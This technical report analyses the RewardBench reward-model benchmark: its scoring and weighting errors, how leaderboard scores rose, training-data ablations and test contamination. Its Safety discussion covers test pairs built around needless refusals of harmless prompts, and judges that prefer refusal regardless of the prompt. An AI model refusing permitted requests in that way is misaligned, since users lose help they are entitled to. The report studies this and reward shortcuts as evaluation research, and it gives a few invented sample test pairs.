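# Saturation of the original RewardBench and what near-ceiling scores reveal

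## What RewardBench tests and how its score is computed (March 2024)

RewardBench is a benchmark for reward models, which read a prompt and an answer and return a number for how good the answer is. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in March 2024 with a public leaderboard. It contains 2,985 pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labeled better (the chosen answer) and one labeled worse (the rejected answer). A model wins a pair if it gives the chosen answer the higher score. The best models passed 90 percent within months. Working out how much of the remaining error comes from the models and how much from the test first requires knowing what the pairs contain and how Ai2 combines the results into a score.

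### Reward models and generative judges

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy to predict people's picks. This copy is the reward model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses its scores to adjust the original model towards higher-scoring answers. Developers can also use the reward model to select the best of several finished answers. In both uses, the reward model's mistakes affect the answers users get. For example, if it scores long answers too high, training makes the language model's answers longer.

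The link between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training minimises $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})})$, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

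A generative judge is a language model that does the same job in writing. It receives both answers with an instruction to compare them, and it writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Researchers use such judges to evaluate chatbots and, increasingly, in place of human labellers. This report uses "judge" for both reward models and generative judges where the difference does not matter.

Many entries on the first leaderboard were chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. A DPO model still defines an implicit reward for each answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the model from which training started. The answer with the higher implicit reward counts as the preferred one.

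### Why Ai2 wanted a direct test

Before RewardBench, researchers mostly evaluated reward models indirectly, by training a chatbot and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. A poor result could come from the reward model or from any other step. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark to examine the reward model by itself.

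Developers who did test a reward model by itself used held-out parts of older preference collections, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data or OpenAI's summarization data. Lambert and colleagues, citing earlier work by Binghai Wang and colleagues, put the ceiling on accuracy for these data at 60 to 70 percent because the annotators disagreed with one another. If 65 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and the test records the choice of one of them, the best possible prediction is A, which will match the record 65 percent of the time. A score of 66 percent on such data could therefore come from either a poor reward model or a nearly perfect one. Newer collections such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no public test set.

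RewardBench was meant to avoid this ceiling through its choice of pairs. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a factual error in the other answer. They argued that a good reward model should pick the right answer in every such pair. The intended maximum score is therefore 100 percent, and any shortfall should be due to the reward model's errors. This is a strong premise that depends entirely on the labels being correct.

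### The pairs

The team filtered 5,123 candidate pairs down to 2,985, which fall into four categories: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). The categories combine 23 source sets, most of them adapted from benchmarks built for other purposes.

| Category | Source set | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
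| Chat | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B, similar average length |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci-003 |
| Chat | MT Bench Easy | 28 | Rated 10 | Rated 1 |
| Chat | MT Bench Medium | 40 | Rated 9 | Rated 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard | MT Bench Hard | 37 | Rated 7 or 8 | Rated 5 or 6 |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better of two ordinary answers, curated by hand | The other answer |
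| Chat Hard | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | Answer to the prompt | Answer to a similar prompt |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | Answer to the prompt | Answer to an off-topic prompt written by GPT-4 |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Answer to the prompt | Deliberately unhelpful GPT-4 answer |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar Manual | 46 | Answer to the prompt | Trick answer, curated by hand |
| Safety | Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | Dangerous text |
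| Safety | Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal | Offensive text |
| Safety | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | Compliance |
| Safety | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Helpful answer | Needless refusal |
| Safety | Do Not Answer | 136 | Refusal | Compliance |
| Reasoning | PRM Math | 447 | Reference solution by a human | Wrong solution by a model |
| Reasoning | HumanEvalPack, six programming languages | 6 × 164 | Correct code | Code with a bug |

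The reason one answer counts as better varies widely between sets. A programmer can check the HumanEvalPack answers by running the code. In the three AlpacaEval sets, the chosen answer is initially the one from the stronger model, and in the MT Bench sets it is the one that a language model judge rated higher. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that they had no human preference data for most source sets, and that they built the pairs semi-automatically and then validated them by hand.

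The following pairs are invented, one for each category, on the pattern of the source set in the second column.

| Category | Pattern | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | How do I keep basil alive indoors? | Specific advice on light, water and pruning | "Put it in the sun and water it." |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar Neighbor | Name three uses of vinegar in cooking. | Three cooking uses, in one plain line | A polished list of ways to clean a kitchen with vinegar |
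| Safety | XSTest Should Respond | How do I shoot a portrait at dusk? | Advice on lenses and exposure | A refusal to help with shooting anyone |
| Reasoning | HumanEvalPack Python | Return the largest number in a list. | A loop that replaces the current best when `x > best` | The same loop with `x < best` |

The Chat Hard pair is meant to mislead the judge. The rejected answer is more attractively written but answers a different question. In the Reasoning pair, the two answers differ by a single character.

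### From wins to a score

A reward model scores the two answers in a pair separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher, by any margin. A generative judge wins by picking the chosen answer. Guessing gives 50 percent, so a score of 90 percent is four fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Accuracy on each source set is the percentage of wins, and a category score is the average of these accuracies, weighted by the number of pairs. For example, ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Meta's Llama 3, scored 97.0, 96.8, 94.7, 100 and 100 percent on the five Chat sets. Together these make 347 wins in 358 pairs, or 96.9 percent. In Chat Hard it won 350 of 456 pairs, or 76.8 percent.

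The Reasoning category departs from this rule. It has 984 code pairs but only 447 math pairs, so weighting by number of pairs would give math less than a third of the weight. In the leaderboard's code, natolambert (Nathan Lambert's account on Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard) therefore entered the number of math pairs as 984 so that math and code count equally. The DPO model tulu-2-dpo-70b scored 88.9 on Reasoning in the paper's earlier results and 74.1 in its later ones, while its Chat score stayed at 97.5. The model was the same, so the drop probably came from a change in the weights within Reasoning.

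The final score is the plain mean of the four categories:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning}}{4}$$

Because the categories differ so much in size, single pairs carry very different weights. One more win adds 0.070 points to the final score in Chat, 0.055 in Chat Hard, and 0.013 in a code set, so five code pairs together count for less than one Chat pair.

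The Safety weights also appear to contain an error. ArmoRM's accuracy on XSTest Should Respond was 87.2 percent, which is 218 wins in 250 pairs and is not possible with 154. Weighted by the counts in the table above, its five Safety accuracies average 90.5. The published figure is 92.2, which matches only if the counts of the two XSTest sets are swapped. The same swap reproduces the published Safety scores of other models. It raises the scores of models that tend to prefer refusals and lowers the scores of those that tend to prefer compliance. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gets 76.3 instead of 71.2, while UltraRM-13b gets 54.3 instead of 58.0. The swap adds about 0.4 points to ArmoRM's final score, a difference that would hardly matter at 75 percent but can change a model's rank near the top of a leaderboard.

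### The fifth part and the two averages

At launch the score had a fifth part, Prior Sets, which averaged results over four of the older preference test sets, with about 17,200 pairs in all. Lambert and colleagues included it for continuity with earlier work, but it brought back the low ceiling that the other categories were meant to avoid. The ceiling of 60 to 70 percent is only approximate for this mixture, since ArmoRM reached 74.3, but no model in the paper came near 90.

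In the first results all five parts had equal weight. A later code change by natolambert halved the weight of Prior Sets, to blunt the advantage of models trained on the public training data that goes with those test sets. The leaderboard code that Ai2 published then gave the five parts the weights 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. For ArmoRM, with category scores of 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3, this means

$$\frac{2\,(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3) + 74.3}{9} = 89.0$$

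Without Prior Sets, the mean of the same four numbers is 90.8. The choice of definition alone moves the model across 90 percent. It also moves different models by different amounts, as the later category scores in the paper show:

| Model | Prior Sets at full weight | At half weight | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.4 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 73.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 |

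The DPO model gains most, because it did worst on the older test sets (52.8 percent, barely above chance).

Prior Sets counted at half weight, but some models had no Prior Sets result, and for those the code averaged only the other four categories. This gave them an advantage, because nearly every model scored low on Prior Sets. In *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's page, Haoxiang-Wang, a developer of ArmoRM, objected that ArmoRM ranked below Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM, which scored 89.0, although ArmoRM would have led by 1.8 points on the four shared categories. He asked for a second score column. Lambert first pointed to a button that already removed Prior Sets from the ranking, then made their removal the default.

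The change therefore came after ArmoRM had joined the leaderboard. In Ai2's *Commit History*, it appears before the maintainers' note about contamination (overlap between training data and test items). It was probably made in mid-2024, though the exact day is unknown. Launch scores need to be converted before they are compared with later ones. Starling-RM-34B, the first leader, had a five-part average of 81.5 in the launch table, but its four categories there average 84.0, which is the figure comparable to later scores. Comparing 81.5 with a later four-category score would overstate progress by 2.5 points.

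### How hard the test was at launch

Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench's source sets to vary in difficulty. Many reward models would come close to 100 percent on some sets, while state-of-the-art language models reached only 60 to 70 percent on others. Even StableLM 2 Zephyr, with only 1.6 billion parameters, scored 100 percent on MT Bench Easy, 98.9 on AlpacaEval Length and 96.6 on Chat as a whole. More than ten models passed 90 percent on AlpacaEval Length, although it was meant to be a more demanding kind of Chat set, since the two answers have a similar average length and a preference for longer text does not help.

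The same small model fell to 46.7 percent on Chat Hard, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Starling-RM-34B, a larger model, won 91 percent of the pairs in LLMBar Natural but only 31.3 percent in LLMBar Neighbor. The Neighbor pairs were designed to mislead judges, and the model preferred the off-topic answer in more than two out of three of them, too often to be explained by guessing.

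Judges had trouble balancing refusal and compliance in the Safety section. Some preferred refusal almost regardless of the prompt, and others preferred compliance. UltraRM-13b picked the right answer in 94.8 percent of the pairs where the prompt only sounded dangerous, but in 18 percent of those where it was dangerous. Lambert and colleagues read the large differences between models as a sign that developers had not yet settled on good practice, which suggests that training data could fix the problem. Scores varied most in Reasoning, from 35 to 97 percent. Lambert and colleagues credited the best models with precise discrimination, since many code pairs differ in only one or two tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). They also warned that the format of the Reasoning answers might contain spurious correlations, which would let a judge pick the right answer without reading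 the code.

Chat, which made up a quarter of the final score, was close to its maximum on the day of release. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9 in Chat, so a perfect result there would have raised its four-category average by less than one point. A perfect result in Chat Hard, where it scored 59.0, would have added more than ten points.

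## How the top scores rose, category by category (March 2024 to July 2025)

The top score rose from Starling-RM-34B's 84.0 in March 2024 to 97.8 sixteen months later. Most of the gain came in the first six months, and that early gain came mostly from Chat Hard, the one category in which Starling-RM-34B had done badly.

### The record holders

Lambert and colleagues published the figures in the first row below. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists those for ArmoRM and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists those for NVIDIA's two models and for the first model from Skywork AI, a laboratory of the Chinese company Kunlun. Skywork's own researchers reported the retrained v0.2 model in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the source for the last row, gives only the average.

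| Date | Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 59.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 84.0 |
| Spring 2024 | ArmoRM (8B) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| September 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| 1 October 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |
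| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| Late 2024 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 96.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 99.1 | 95.1 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | – | – | – | – | 97.8 |

Papers report different scores for some of these models. In the first Skywork paper, Liu and colleagues give overall scores of 90.8 for ArmoRM and 92.2 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Only their Safety scores differ from the table's category scores, with 92.2 for both models instead of 90.5 and 91.5. ArmoRM's lower Safety score, 90.5, matches the correct XSTest weights, so Ai2 had probably fixed the swap in the meantime.

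Other gaps are harder to explain. In 2025 Liu and colleagues listed Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward at 93.9 instead of 94.1. They also listed Starling-RM-34B at 80.8, although the category scores reported by Lambert and colleagues average 84.0 at launch and 82.7 later. A lead of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that one model is better when the scores come from different papers.

### Which categories moved

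The top score in Chat did not rise. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from spring 2024, scored 99.4, winning 356 of 358 pairs. No record holder in the table matched it, and two of them scored 95.8, or 343 wins. Winning 13 fewer pairs lowers the average by 0.9 points, which a model can make up by winning 17 more pairs in Chat Hard. There may be a real trade-off between the two categories. The more polished answer tends to be the chosen one in Chat and the rejected one in Chat Hard, so a judge that gives less credit for polish would gain in Chat Hard and lose a little in Chat.

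Two models scored above 90 in Reasoning in the launch results of March 2024, including Starling-RM-34B with 90.3. Ai2 then gave math and code equal weight, and Starling's score in the later results was 88.5. Under the present weights, ArmoRM reached 97.3 in spring 2024, and another Llama 3 model from the same developers reached 94.7.

The top Safety score also passed 90 that spring. Starling had scored 89.9 in March. ArmoRM scored above 90 whichever weights are used for XSTest, and Cohere-0514, a reward model whose name suggests a date of 14 May, scored 92.3.

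The top Chat Hard score first passed 90 percent in September 2024, when Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B won 417 of the 456 pairs, or 91.4 percent. Liu and colleagues described it as the only model above 90 in the category. By 1 October, TextEval-Llama3.1-70B had also passed 90, with a score of 90.1. None of the next three record holders won more than 417 pairs.

The next table splits the rise in the average into the part that each category contributed.

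| Category | March to September 2024 (Starling to Skywork-Gemma) | September to late 2024 (Skywork-Gemma to INF-ORM) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Chat Hard | +8.1 | −0.1 |
| Safety | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Reasoning | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Average | +9.8 | +1.3 |

Chat Hard drove the rise to 93.8, as the common account says, but the next 1.3 points came from Reasoning and Safety. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward set the record of 1 October even though it got 26 fewer Chat Hard pairs right than the Skywork model, because it made up for them in other categories. Wang and colleagues attributed this deficit to the parts of Chat Hard that use GPT-4's verdicts as labels.

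### Training data: the Skywork ablation

The best evidence on what drove the rise comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time. Liu and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, on three collections of preference pairs. Preference 700K is an older public mixture that Hanze Dong and colleagues assembled from eight sources, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and UltraFeedback. Preference 378K combines all seven newer public datasets that Liu and colleagues considered, and the 80K collection is a subset they selected from it.

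| Base model | Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 700K | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 378K | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80K | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 700K | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 378K | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
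| Gemma-2-27B | 80K | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

The numbers support a narrower conclusion than Liu and colleagues' summary of quality over quantity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the move from 700K to 80K added 5.6 points to the average, but 4.9 of these came from the change of sources, before any selection. On Chat Hard, the new sources added 17.2 points and selection added 2.8. Selection clearly reduced the amount of training needed. Both newer runs went through their data twice, so the 80K model scored slightly higher than the other with about a fifth of the training.

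Wang and colleagues cite a similar contrast from NVIDIA's earlier work. Models built on Llama 3 70B scored no higher than 60 percent in Chat Hard after training on Helpful and Harmless, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset. Trained on HelpSteer2, about 10,000 pairs with careful human ratings, the same base model scored above 80 percent. The older datasets were apparently so noisy that a 70-billion-parameter model learned little from them about close comparisons.

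### What the 80K collection contains

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Who picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
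| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |
| Total | 81,973 | | |

Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of fully synthetic datasets. A chat model received only the opening of a conversation template and filled in a plausible user question. The model then wrote five answers, and ArmoRM, a former RewardBench leader, scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, so ArmoRM supplied most of the labels for a later leader.

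Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two answers. They kept the top 30 percent of the math pairs and of the code pairs, but only the top 10 percent of everything else. They also corrected the scores by hand, because ArmoRM tended to rate answers from the 8B model above those from the 70B models. Math and code, the two subjects of RewardBench's Reasoning category, make up 46 percent of the finished collection.

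WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless prompts with answers that comply or refuse. Liu and colleagues made refusal the chosen answer for harmful prompts and compliance the chosen answer for harmless ones, as the Safety category does. They used only prompts written to trick a model. At first they included all of these, but the reward model's general accuracy fell by more than its safety improved, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their model already got right.

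Chen and colleagues, who reused the collection in 2025, found a flaw in Magpie Ultra, its second-largest source. The rejected answers in Magpie Ultra consistently contain a marker that opens a chat turn, while the chosen answers do not, so a model can learn to tell them apart by the marker alone. This shortcut would help on RewardBench only if the rejected answers there also had the marker, so it more likely wasted a third of the training data than raised the score. They left Magpie Ultra out of their own training.

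### How close OffsetBias comes to Chat Hard

Better labels from Magpie are unlikely to explain the jump in Chat Hard, where ArmoRM ranked only 76.8 percent of the pairs correctly and Skywork's larger model ranked 91.4 percent correctly. OffsetBias is a more obvious candidate. Park and colleagues made it to counter biases such as the preference for longer answers, and its rejected answers look well-formed but contain specific errors.

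The four LLMBar sets built to mislead judges, which make up 319 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, follow much the same plan. GPT-4 helped produce material for both collections. The defects differ somewhat, because in the 226 pairs of LLMBar Neighbor and GPTInst, the rejected answer may have no errors and simply answer a different prompt. The two collections are therefore similar in design, which doesn't require them to share any test items.

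Training on such pairs seems to help. Park and colleagues' reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, scored 81.8 in Chat Hard. FsfairX, which has a Llama 3 base of the same size but was trained on Preference 700K, scored 65.1. In LLMBar Neighbor, Starling-RM-34B had ranked 31.3 percent of the pairs correctly, and Skywork's 27B model ranked 89.6 percent correctly. Liu and colleagues did not report a Skywork run without OffsetBias, so the data's exact share of the gain is unknown. High accuracy is possible without OffsetBias data, since Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward reached 88.8 percent with none, though its base model was much larger.

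### Base models and training methods

In the Skywork ablation, the choice of base model had a smaller effect than the choice of training data. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-27B added 0.8 to 1.3 points on each of the three data collections, while replacing the 700K collection with the 80K one added 5.6 or 5.7 points, depending on the base model.

A newer base model may help Reasoning more than Chat Hard. FsfairX, built on Llama 3 8B, averages 84.7, while Skywork's run with Llama-3.1-8B on the same 700K pairs averages 86.9. Most of the difference is in Reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 93.0, while Chat Hard gained only 2.2 points. This is a single comparison between two teams' training runs, but it fits the rest of the record, in which better base models brought Reasoning close to its ceiling early and Chat Hard improved later, with better data.

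Judges built on very small base models score lower. In 2025 Liu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on one large dataset. The versions based on Qwen3 scored 85.2 with 0.6 billion parameters, 90.3 with 1.7 billion, 93.4 with 4 billion and 93.7 with 8 billion, so the gains shrank quickly as size increased. Llama-3.1-8B reached 96.4 on the same data, 2.7 points more than the Qwen3 model of equal size. Even the smallest of these models beat the top score at RewardBench's launch, set by Starling-RM-34B, which is more than fifty times as large.

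Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the standard Bradley-Terry loss on Gemma-2-27B, and none beat the standard loss's score of 93.8. Six scored within 1.5 points of it. The seventh, which classifies each chosen or rejected answer separately as right or wrong, fell to 87.6 because its Chat score dropped to 74.9.

NVIDIA's researchers had more success. They asked three to five people to compare the two answers to each prompt in HelpSteer2 and say how strongly they preferred one. After discarding tasks on which the annotators disagreed too much, the researchers had 6,766 pairs for training. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base, the standard loss gave an average of 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised this to 92.7, and starting from a model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings raised it to 93.7. Finally, the researchers moved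 the model's weights further in the direction of the last training stage, which gave 94.1. Together, these steps added 2.6 points, roughly half as much as Skywork's change of data.

### Prompted models and trained judges

General chat models used as judges without special training were far behind the top scores in autumn 2024. GPT-4o scored 86.7, about the same as Skywork's 8B model with the old 700K data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2. The cleanest comparison is between Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0 when prompted, and NVIDIA's reward model, which has the same base and scored 94.1. The two scored about the same in Chat (97.2 and 97.5), but training added 12 to 16 points in each of the other categories.

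Writing out a verdict is not what held the prompted models back. Developers who trained a generative judge for the task came close to the best reward models:

| Judge | Year | Use | Chat Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | Prompted | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 2024 | Prompted | 74.0 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2024 | Prompted | 70.2 | 84.0 |
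| SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge | 2024 | Trained | 84.8 | 92.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | Trained | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| EvalPlanner (Llama-3.1-70B) | 2025 | Trained | – | 93.9 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 2025 | Trained | – | 93.3 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 2025 | Trained | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 2025 | Trained | 78.3 | 86.0 |

The sources also differ on RM-R1. Chen and colleagues, who developed it, report a score of 91.4, while Liu and colleagues report 92.9. For DeepSeek-GRM-27B, Chen and colleagues report 86.0, against 88.5 from Liu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' Safety and Reasoning scores for GPT-4o are swapped compared with both earlier papers, which leaves the average unchanged.

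The judge models of 2025 generate long reasoning before giving a verdict. RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning problem, it works out its own solution and checks both answers against it. For a chat prompt, it writes a list of weighted criteria. Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate about 8,700 written judgments from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for picking the labeled winner and −1 otherwise. RM-R1 did not set a RewardBench record. Its larger version scored 95.2 in Reasoning, where one might expect the method to help most, but plain reward models had already reached 99.1. Its Chat Hard score was about eight points below INF-ORM's.

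### From 95 to 97.8

After September 2024 the top of the leaderboard became rather uniform. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They name INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B as one of the models that used the Skywork data. They took this uniformity as a sign of stagnation in open reward models, even though RewardBench scores had kept rising slowly.

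By late 2024, developers could push the score higher than the public record shows. After releasing their first models, Liu and colleagues checked the 80K collection again, by hand and with several language models, and cut it to 66,000 pairs. A new 27B model trained on these scored 96.3. With 20,000 more Magpie pairs it scored 96.8, well above INF-ORM's later 95.1. They did not release the model, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

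For the second Skywork series, Liu and colleagues returned to very large datasets, gathering 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small part of them and could use search engines and language models as aids. Language models labeled further pairs using the human decisions as examples, and reward models then filtered the rest. The best 8B model trained on the remaining 26 million pairs scored 96.4. A second, experimental version, which also used discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, scored 97.8. That score has since raised questions about whether its training data overlapped with the test.

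Size alone did not cause this. Earlier in the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved the models' average over several benchmarks. In a separate trial, selection by language models alone raised that average by 0.1 points, while selection by people raised it by 2.3. At 300 times the scale of the 80K collection, the choice of pairs still mattered more than their number.

The 97.8 is hard to interpret without category scores. The best earlier scores were 99.4 in Chat, 91.4 in Chat Hard, 95.1 in Safety and 99.1 in Reasoning, each from a different model. A model that matched all four would average 96.3. To reach 97.8 with those scores in the other three categories, a model would need 97.6 in Chat Hard, which means 11 errors in 456 pairs, compared with 39 for the previous best model in that category.

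## Overlap between training data and the test (autumn 2024 to 2025)

Doubts about Skywork's scores predate the 97.8 result. In autumn 2024, shortly after Skywork's 27B reward model took the lead with 93.8, the RewardBench team told its developers that about 5,000 prompts in their 80K training collection overlapped with prompts in the test. Nearly all of them came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B.

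### The suspected route

Test prompts are unlikely to appear in a Magpie dataset, because the language model makes up the user's questions itself, without existing ones to copy. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, natolambert wrote that he would never have expected a problem there. His best guess was that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on some of the prompts, in which case the model could have reproduced them from memory.

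This overlap could have arisen even if Meta never trained on RewardBench itself. RewardBench took its prompts from older collections, including LLMBar, and some of LLMBar's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. The same prompt could therefore have ended up separately in RewardBench and in Llama's training data. Nobody has traced the individual prompts, and Liu and colleagues called the root cause unclear.

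### What the matching script finds and misses

The script that natolambert published looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, with n from 7 to 13. It flags a training prompt that has even one such run in common with any RewardBench prompt. Two prompts that share 13 consecutive words also share 7, so the real threshold is 7. Longer runs only raise the overlap score, which adds up all the shared runs. If two prompts have a single unbroken passage of $m$ words in common, with $m$ at least 13 and no repetition inside it, the score is

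$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (m - n + 1) = 7m - 63$$

The three example matches that natolambert printed have scores of 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. All three are plainly copies, and the longest is a prompt that proposes a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. The script lists matches from highest score to lowest, so if these are the top three, no other match shares a passage longer than 51 words.

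A short match can be accidental. Two unrelated math problems that both begin "Find the number of positive integers less than" share eight words. The script also misses some exact copies because its word counter discards one-letter words. For example, "How do I shoot a portrait at dusk?" keeps only six words, too few to match anything. Only 2 of the 404 XSTest pairs had a match, but XSTest consists largely of such short questions, so the low count is weak evidence that the pairs were absent from the training data.

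Rewording a prompt defeats the method. "How many primes are there below 50?" and "Count the prime numbers smaller than 50" mean the same thing but share no long run of words. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, pointed out that a language model can now easily produce such paraphrases, and that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can also hide a copy. The script also compares only the prompts, not the answers.

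Liu and colleagues ran it on both versions of their own collection and on two older preference datasets:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 (original) | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 (cleaned) | 460 | 445 |

The 673 matches cover at most 22.5 percent of RewardBench, because the published script searches each part of the Skywork collection separately and counts a test pair again for each part in which it finds a match. The 297 code matches may come from roughly 50 separate problems, since HumanEvalPack has the same 164 problems in six programming languages and each language has between 44 and 53 matches.

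Skywork v0.1 has eight flagged training prompts for every matched test prompt, and Preference 700K has nineteen. Ratios this high suggest that many matches are stock phrases, although a language model might also reproduce a memorized prompt several times. When Liu and colleagues cleaned the data for the second Skywork series, they required a shared run of 13 words, and about 23 percent of the flagged samples were still false alarms. The share is presumably higher at 7 words.

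Preference 700K matched the most test prompts, but the models Liu and colleagues trained on it scored well below those they trained on newer data. Having many test prompts in the training data is evidently not enough for a high score.

### Retraining on the cleaned data

For v0.2, Liu and colleagues removed 4,957 pairs from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 in the whole collection. They then retrained both their models. The second column below groups natolambert's counts by category.

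| Category | Matches in v0.1 | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 of 358 | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 41 of 456 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 65 of 740 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 530 of 1,431 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Total or average | 673 of 2,985 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Liu and colleagues wrote that scores rose in every category except Chat, which is true of the 8B model but not of the 27B model. The 27B model gained slightly in Chat and fell in Chat Hard, from 417 correct pairs to 410. The 8B model gained about five pairs in Chat Hard.

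They argued that real contamination would have made scores higher before the removal than after it, and it had not. They suspected that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. The category scores support the first point, since nearly four fifths of the matches were in Reasoning, where both models improved after the removal.

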